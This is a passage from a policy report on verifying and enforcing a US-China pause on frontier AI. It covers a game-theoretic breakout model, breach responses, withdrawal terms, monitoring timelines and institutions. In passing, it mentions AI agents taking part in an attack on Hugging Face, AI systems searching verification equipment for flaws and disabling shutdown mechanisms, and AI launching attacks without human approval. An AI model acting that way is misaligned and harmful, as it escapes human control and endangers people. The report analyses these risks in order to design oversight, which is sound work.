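| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never starts |

If monitoring were half the price, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Shared safety research helps by making the pause less dangerous. In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement raised the follower's rate to the leader's, the simulated risk of catastrophe over the 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the example, which makes cooperation more valuable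 and cheating less tempting. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the change would still be worthwhile if that raised the price of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

A more equal rival is harder to restrain. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither government in the example would pay for that, but both would at half the price. If the two countries also had equally capable models, any breakout would immediately put the cheating country ahead, and the time left to respond would depend on how large a lead is needed to decide the contest. If a six-month lead were enough, the agreement could never start, but if it took a 12-month lead, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

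A longer American lead, which McGuire wants, should give Washington more time to respond, but it might make the agreement less attractive to Beijing. If the leader expected a race to give it 55 per cent of strategic control rather than 50, the follower would be more tempted to break out, and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

Halving diffusion would also lengthen the follower's catch-up time, to 14.9 months, whereas slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months. Better security at American laboratories could therefore give Washington more time to respond. Publishing the laboratories' algorithms, as Plan A proposes, would reduce that time.

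### Limits of the model

Gan's study is a single-author working paper, and Gan says that no evidence guided the values given to survival and control. The price of monitoring is also invented. Readers can check the critical window with a calculator, but the exact end date has no predictive value. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds whenever the follower's research capacity grows while both countries' models stay the same. Gan found almost the same end date, month 19.1, after doubling the assumed time for full-speed development to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists.

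Deterrence in the model is also weak, because 68 per cent of breakouts attempted at the threshold would still succeed. A rational government wouldn't attempt one, because the risk of being caught cancels the gain, but a reckless or mistaken government might. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. Even the most monitoring that both governments would pay for would let 51 per cent of breakouts succeed.

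Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody has to decide how to respond to a doubtful alarm. Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, and exposing those could do more harm. Even when an agreement can be sustained, a race remains a stable outcome, because each country would race if it expected the other to.

In the model, the follower also counts as having won as soon as it passes the leader's frozen position. This is a strong assumption, because in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would overtake the leader but still lose the race. The leader would restart with far greater research capacity and be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The 6.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary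 lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to disable the leader's defences. If Fearon is right that AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent, governments may have more time than Gan's example suggests.

### How fear of a race changes the critical window

Gan assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but a shock could change governments' estimates of that risk. The next table varies only this risk. Its results are new calculations using Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper. The end dates for 30 and 50 per cent are interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.

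| Perceived risk of catastrophe in a race | Payoff from racing | Critical window | Last month the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 17.3 months | Never starts |
| 30% | 1.3 | 10.3 months | About 6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 months | About 28 |
| Above about 53% | Below 0.6 | None | Never starts |

If the governments estimate the danger of the race at 20 per cent, no agreement holds, because they would need 17.3 months to respond and have only 12. As the race looks more dangerous, the agreement becomes more valuable to both governments, and they will pay for more monitoring. A shock that raised their estimates from 30 to 50 per cent would extend the agreement from about six months to more than two years, even if inspection technology did not improve.

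Above about 53 per cent, the threat to resume the race stops being credible. A government that caught its rival cheating would get a payoff of 0.6 from letting the rival go ahead and less from resuming the race. If the rival knows this, it has no reason to fear being caught, and more inspectors would not help. The two governments are then playing Chicken, in which each hopes the other will give way.

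Gan finds the same problem in a more dangerous version of the model, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to resume racing is not credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement is then supportable only until month 10.4. Two very frightened governments might therefore have to go through the first six months, when a breakout would be most dangerous, without a credible threat from the leader to deter one.

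The 53 per cent limit depends on the assumption that only a race has become more dangerous. If the risk from one country's breakout stayed at half the risk from a race, the limit would be 56 per cent. The critical window would also change more sharply, to 13.1 months if the race risk were 30 per cent and 3.3 months if it were 50 per cent.

Greater fear of the rival, by contrast, lengthens the critical window. If the risk of catastrophe in a race stayed at 40 per cent but strategic control were worth 6 instead of 4, the window would be 8.6 months and the agreement would end at about month 12. The threat to resume racing would also be credible up to a risk of 65 per cent, because a government with more to lose would be less willing to let its rival win.

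### Responding to a breach

In Gan's model, governments can only resume development or wait. A real agreement could include milder responses that would better suit doubtful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could ask for clarification, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to computing there, or impose partial penalties. These steps would protect an honest country from punishment over a faulty sensor.

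Suppose a breakout begins at month 12 of Gan's pause, when the window for a response is 8.6 months. If inspectors need four months to find evidence, and another three months go to clarification, a challenge inspection and a political decision (one month each), the other side has less than seven weeks left to restart its own programme.

Halting work early at the suspected site would avoid much of this pressure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch chips off whenever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used. Inspectors could then keep investigating without giving a cheat more time to compute. This could work well at a declared data centre, but inspectors can't halt work at a site they haven't found.

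A breach may also come from a company or a customer renting its chips, rather than from the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations, since they are likely to notice them before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report a huge training run on its territory would then find it harder to blame a company.

If these steps fail, the wronged side can resume development. The threat to resume is more credible if that side has kept its researchers, data and chips ready, because even a two-month delay in resuming would bring the end of Gan's example agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. But a laboratory that is ready to restart is also ready to break out of the agreement. Inspectors would have to watch such laboratories especially closely, even though both countries have the most to hide there.

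Sanctions would be slower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares AI enforcement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a violation can go to the UN Security Council. That could work against a smaller country, but the United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. They could still restrict trade with each other, as they already do, but a country that expected a decisive lead within months would probably not give it up to avoid tariffs.

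Governments could also disable the violator's compute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by CNAS for chips that stop working without a valid operating licence. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Other designs would shut a chip down after a set amount of computation.

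Chip licences that expire are safer than a remote shutdown that someone has to order. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a council disable chips remotely, but the United States and China could each veto the decision. If each country's chips instead needed a new licence from the other country every 30 days, that country could decline to renew it after a violation. The violator could then compute for at most another 30 days, unless it broke the licensing lock. Older and smuggled chips would have no such lock, and both governments would have to give a rival power over computers that their civilian economies depend on.

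Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* therefore assumes that neither side could halt the other's development. Finke expects the main consequence of cheating to be a damaged reputation. That would deter cheating much less than the resumed race in Gan's model, especially if the cheating side expected to win.

Finally, a government could sabotage or bomb the data centre, at the risk of war between nuclear powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radars that can show whether missiles are in the air. For AI, the comparable evidence might be the conflicting judgments of a panel of experts. A government would find it very hard to order an attack based on such evidence, and its rival would know that.

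### Leaving an agreement openly

A government that no longer wants an agreement can withdraw instead of cheating. Finke reviewed the exit terms of earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out how a member could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. Finke also found that none specified when that purpose would have been achieved and the treaty could end.

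Arms treaties have had different rules for withdrawal. The 1972 treaty on missile defences let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the decision before it took effect, and announced it again in 2003, but many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't require a reason, but members could not leave for about 14 years and had to give two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

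For AI, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, with a cap on training compute from the start. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The 1985 ozone convention also left details for later, but it imposed no binding cuts until governments added the Montreal Protocol two years later.

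Finke postpones setting the conditions for lifting the cap because each obvious option has a flaw. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but a country that wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a good record under the cap would not prove that stronger models were safe. Governments could ask a council of experts, but they might disagree with it about which risks matter most. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the agreement to lapse would spend the final months preparing to race.

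Finke's proposal would also let a government withdraw at four months' notice, in case a third country suddenly acquires enough chips to reach the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period is meant to leave members free to respond by the time that country's data centre opens. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no third country could do this.

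Requiring notice of withdrawal would also give the United States and China some protection from each other. At month 24 of Gan's example, a follower that gave notice, waited four months and then began training would need about 8.9 months in total to catch up. That is longer than the critical window, so the leader would have time to prepare. But a follower that had already started training in secret could give notice just before inspectors reached the building where it was training, and claim to be leaving lawfully. To prevent this, inspections of the departing country would have to continue throughout the notice period.

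A five-year term would outlast the agreement in every version of Gan's example. Governments could shorten the term, make the detection deadline stricter over time, or stop the growth in compute that causes the problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the governing council limit annual chip production to replacements and modest expansion, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

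### Making progress reversible

Plan A would instead let compute grow and have the two countries destroy the new data centres if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the race could otherwise resume with 10 or even 100 times as much compute.

Reversibility would let people use far more AI in the meantime. It would also make signing less risky, particularly for the United States, which would otherwise give up an advantage in compute that it might never recover. If the threat of destruction were credible, neither country would gain from stockpiling chips before a breakout. Putting data centres in third countries and using chips that need regular permission from the rival would make the threat easier to carry out without attacking either country's territory.

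Davidson warns in a critique for Forethought that a breakout might succeed before anyone confirmed it. The cheating country could use millions of AI systems as able as human experts to look for flaws in the verification equipment, and could disable the shutdown mechanisms in advance.

Carrying out the threat might also leave the wronged country worse off. If Beijing destroyed the new data centres to punish American cheating, it would restore the old American advantage in compute and put itself in a much worse position. Davidson suggests that AI systems might have to launch the attack without human approval, which would be hard to reconcile with what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen.

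Either government could also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic of Plan A imagines that China might destroy both countries' compute to gain an advantage if its economy depended less on AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely organised arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited the critic to propose better rules.

A limit on chip production would be less drastic. If it stopped research capacity from growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking without anyone having to destroy data centres. A three-year pause would sacrifice a lot of compute, which would otherwise grow 64-fold at the rate Gan assumes. But governments would bear that loss gradually and could reverse the decision by building more chips, whereas a threat to destroy data centres might require them to accept an enormous loss within hours,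 on uncertain evidence.

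## How quickly verification could start once both sides want it

If Washington and Beijing both wanted an agreement, they could start some checks within weeks. The checks that would support the strictest limits would take years to develop, because engineers have not finished building the equipment or testing it against someone determined to cheat. Governments can change their minds much faster, as they did when they agreed to a dialogue within six weeks of the Mythos announcement.

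### What could start in weeks, months and years

The table assumes that both governments cooperate. The boundaries are rough.

| How soon | Measure | What it needs first | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Declarations of the largest data centres | Each government's own list | Sites left off the list |
| Weeks | Incident channel | Staff and a definition of an incident | Whatever the sender leaves out |
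| Weeks | Satellite watching | Satellites that both sides already have | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Weeks | Halt at named sites | An order that companies must obey | Work at other sites |
| Months | Inspectors, chip counts, cameras and seals | Trained people and a right of entry | Undeclared chips |
| Months | Simple limits on network traffic | Permission to install equipment | Training that sends little data |
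| Years | Secure traffic recorders and power sensors | Tests against a state that cheats | Sites without the equipment |
| Years | Data centre that both sides trust | Agreement on who builds and guards it | Work that the operator never logged |
| Years | New chips that report or restrict their use | New designs, and replacement of old chips | Old chips |

A halt at named sites is the strongest of the quick measures. A data centre that shuts down completely stops giving off heat, which the other side's satellites can confirm. But a shutdown is expensive. The data centre at Horinger cost $6.4 billion, and if its owner expected to use it for five years, each idle month would waste more than $100 million. Governments would probably prefer to stop training and keep the chips serving customers, but a satellite can't tell which of the two the chips are doing.

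AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a halt of this kind for American companies, which would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. It says Washington could require this with "essentially no further preparation". Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and the project treats the halt as a stopgap. Beijing would have little reason to believe American auditors, so it would want its own inspectors on site.

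Inspectors need little technology, but each side would have to recruit and train them. The world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s, enough to fill at most 2,000 sites with the equivalent of 10,000 each. About 1,450 of those sites would be in the United States. If the actual US number were a tenth of that, and each site needed five inspectors to keep one on duty at all hours, China would have to send more than 700 people. The US agency that inspected Soviet missile bases started with about 40 people, and it began inspections almost seven months after the treaty was signed.

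Verification that relies on new chips would take longest, because owners would have to replace the old ones. If every chip made after a certain date had secure monitoring, and the world's compute kept doubling every nine months, older chips would supply only 16 per cent of it two years later. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. That 16 per cent would still include every chip that existed on the starting date.

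### The schedule in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues describe six undated stages towards their treaty and call the sequence hypothetical. The two governments begin with joint declarations and research on verification. They then set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits while testing ways to check how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage, and the last two deal with making superintelligence safe.

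Washington and Beijing have not followed this order. They have agreed to an incident channel, which resembles a second-stage measure, but have not publicly made the first-stage pledge not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Testing the verification checks during the negotiation is also risky, because bad results can set back the talks, as they did in January 1959.

The draft does give dates for bringing existing chips under monitoring once the treaty is in force. The largest clusters come first.

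| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for monitoring | Time the smallest cluster in the group needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a forbidden training run. Larger clusters are faster, so one with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s could finish eight forbidden runs if it escaped monitoring until day 10. Owners would have to report all these clusters by day 100, but the authorities would spend up to two years looking for small, unreported ones.

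"Day 1" also depends on earlier preparation. By then, each government should already be tracking its clusters of more than 1,000 H100s. It should also have prepared secure buildings for chips that have to move, installed cameras and devices that limit network traffic, and trained staff. Scher and colleagues do not say how long this preparation would take.

### Why the published estimates differ

Estimates of when verification could be ready range from immediately to more than eight years, largely because their authors are describing different things.

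| Source | What would be ready | Time needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors counting chips and installing cameras | Could start immediately | The host admits them |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring of existing clusters above 16 H100s | 1 day to 2 years after the treaty starts | Governments have prepared beforehand |
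| AI Futures Project | Verification technology for Plan A | 1 to 2 years | Both governments want the deal |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on AI development and use in data centres | A few years | Serious effort |
| Ansari | The hardware measures a treaty most needs | 6 to 8 years or more | New kinds of chip |

Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political obstacles, but their estimate is still shorter than Ansari's because one of their schemes doesn't have to wait for new chips. It adds specialised monitoring hardware to existing data centres and builds a shared data centre for confidential checks. The one-to-two-year figure for Plan A comes from a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), which also gives the plan's assumption that untrackable compute will not become feasible for ten years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for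 Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems do not yet exist.

The estimate of "a few years" counts from the start of serious effort, so if governments wait for a shock before they pay for this work, the few years will start then. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, says that technical demonstrations are still at an early stage and that the field lacks people, money and coordination. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists work that has to start early, including shared data centres, chips that can only run finished models, and better protection of model weights against theft.

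### How far AI could advance during a negotiation

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months on a stricter measure that requires 80 per cent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at about four months in June. IFP and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* both use a slower figure of roughly seven months for software engineering,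 and the Noahpinion piece gives five months for cybersecurity.

The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. If the length of the tasks AI models can do doubles every four months, it would double 2.25 times during a negotiation that long, an increase of about 4.8 times. If a model could do a 16-hour task when talks opened, its successor could do a 76-hour task when they ended.

| Doubling time | Doublings in nine months | Growth | What a 16-hour horizon would become |
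|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.1 | 8.4 times | 135 hours, or 17 working days |
| 4 months | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 76 hours, or almost 10 working days |
| 5 months | 1.8 | 3.5 times | 56 hours, or 7 working days |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.4 times | 39 hours, or 5 working days |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview already reached that level in the spring, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued. Time horizons also do not measure danger, since a model may handle long programming tasks well and still be poor at designing a weapon.

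Other changes would affect a treaty more directly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed on the first day of talks would have to be lowered to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP nine months later to have the same effect. The stock of chips would have roughly doubled over those nine months. Models might also be able to do much of AI research by then, in which case Scher and colleagues think governments would have to control inference as well as training.

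Negotiators could deal with some of this by agreeing on a procedure instead of a number. The MIRI draft would let a technical body revise definitions and methods, though the American and Chinese members of the governing council could each veto a change. Better AI may also help engineers design monitoring equipment, but it would do less to speed up construction of a shared data centre or to persuade generals to let foreigners into one.

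### What governments could do if the politics came first

The two governments could limit an agreement to what they can already check. They might agree to report incidents, declare large sites and keep training runs below a cap near today's frontier, which satellites could help enforce. Neither side would risk much if the other cheated, but AI development would continue and might harm people in both countries and elsewhere. The partial test ban was also limited to what countries could check, and the nuclear powers went on testing underground for three decades.

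The two governments could instead accept stricter limits with crude checks for a short time. Inspectors would live at the main sites, count chips and restrict network traffic, while each government used its own intelligence to look for hidden sites. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at half its top speed, could do about a sixth of the computation used to train Grok 4 in three months and nearly two-thirds in a year. A gap in the checks therefore matters much more in a long agreement than in a short one.

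Gan's example of a pause, which uses invented numbers, also suggests that crude checks are most tolerable at the beginning. In the example, slow inspectors are good enough at first, but the agreement fails after about 19 months. Better equipment would therefore be useful if it arrived within one year but too late if it took three.

Crude checks would be riskier for Washington than for Beijing, because Washington could lose its lead to a secret project they missed. Beijing would face more risk from inspection, since inspectors would still know what they had learned about its chips if the arrangement lapsed.

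The quickest choice is to freeze first and verify later. The nuclear powers did this in late 1958, when they stopped testing while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly started again, and the United States needed almost eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. An uninspected freeze puts most of the risk on the side that obeys it and lets its preparations lapse. In AI, that would more likely be the side with a free press and company employees who are more willing to talk. The side that is behind in AI also takes a risk, because a temporary freeze might leave it behind permanently.

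An expiry date would limit these risks. Both sides could, for example, stop training at their largest sites for 90 days and resume automatically unless inspectors had arrived by then. After a severe shock, a brief freeze followed by crude checks would probably waste the least time, but only if the governments had already decided which sites to close and which inspectors to send.

### Missing institutions in both capitals

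Even a government that wanted to cooperate might not know which of its agencies should do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* builds on an argument by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, that overlapping agencies and mandates will make US-China dialogue difficult. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the officials who can decide what happens to frontier models are not the people who know how to test them.

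In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it can't block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in secret since April 2024, but those tests are for nuclear and radiological risks. Bessent, who leads the talks, has a small staff, and his department has not traditionally dealt with AI.

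An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order largely leaves out other dangers, such as loss of control.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls the registration of AI services, other ministries run industrial policy, and the security services and army have their own interests. No agency both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over the rest. The nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, but it is a network of institutes and doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but can't give orders to the more powerful bodies.

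American evaluators who discovered a dangerous ability in a new model would have no obvious Chinese counterpart to tell, and a Chinese laboratory would have similar trouble finding one in Washington. The Geneva talks collapsed after the American administration changed, which Asia Society blames mainly on their dependence on diplomats and White House staff without technical capacity. It expects the new process to take at least one or two years and to produce modest arrangements on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than a single treaty.

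That is as long as the more optimistic estimates for the equipment, so the shortage of suitable officials could delay verification as much as the engineering could. A shock might lead both presidents to appoint someone with real authority within days, but it could not produce several hundred experienced evaluators.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and work that can start now

People building frontier AI have asked Washington to prepare. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives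 had signed it, and IFP later put the number of signatories at over 1,300.

The letter in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. IFP criticises the letter for giving little evidence that AI research is close to full automation and for leaving "pacing" vague, but agrees that the risk justifies some preparation. IFP fears that without preparation, a frightened public would push politicians into crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

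Each government could do much of this preparation without an agreement with the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said each would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff to the channel. Each could also give its evaluators a secure budget. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, about 1 per cent of the cost of the Horinger data centre.

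Verification research also needs an institution to run it. IFP proposes a consortium of CAISI and industry to build test sites and eventually a data centre where every part can be checked. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes putting a similar project in one of the Energy Department's national laboratories and hiring Nvidia through a defence contract, because the laboratory would have experience with handling secrets and inspecting weapons, and Nvidia knows its own chips. Beijing would still need equivalent work on Huawei's chips.

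Some tasks need both countries but not a treaty. They could agree on what terms such as "serious incident" mean. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, could serve as a starting point because it already includes a system for grading risks and covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. IFP suggests using the existing dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for periods of rapid progress. Officials could also draft treaty texts with the numbers left blank. The negotiators of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty finished in ten days partly because they had a draft from the previous year.

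### Objections to preparing early

If Washington started to train inspectors, Beijing might conclude that the Americans were frightened and hold out for better terms. Many Chinese commentators already read Washington's interest in the dialogue that way. But a government can fund most of this preparation without mentioning a treaty because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, many of the same methods would help it regulate companies at home. IFP would tighten chip controls at the same time. Beijing is very unlikely to see that combination as weakness, but it might well see it as another trap.

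Joint work could also leak secrets. Washington keeps its new cyber test classified because the thresholds alone could reveal what American hackers can do. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which many in Washington would regard as a request for American technology. Triolo thinks the incident channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. The safest joint tests would use older chips and a model that anyone can download. They would show whether the monitoring equipment works, without putting either side's best model at risk, but they couldn't prove that the equipment would protect such a model.

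The most serious objection to preparation is that it could lull governments into thinking they had dealt with the danger. A minister who has funded a research programme and opened a hotline can tell voters that the problem is under control. Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A. Monitoring can detect violations, but it can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the rules as leaders and the balance of power change. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency, and officials who have never met would probably handle an emergency worse.

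Governments would find it harder to deceive themselves about whether the checks were ready if they set targets with deadlines and let independent teams publish any failures. They could require that, within a year, one such team try to hide a training run from the monitoring equipment at a working data centre. If the team succeeded, engineers would know what to fix, and ministers could not honestly claim that the system was ready.
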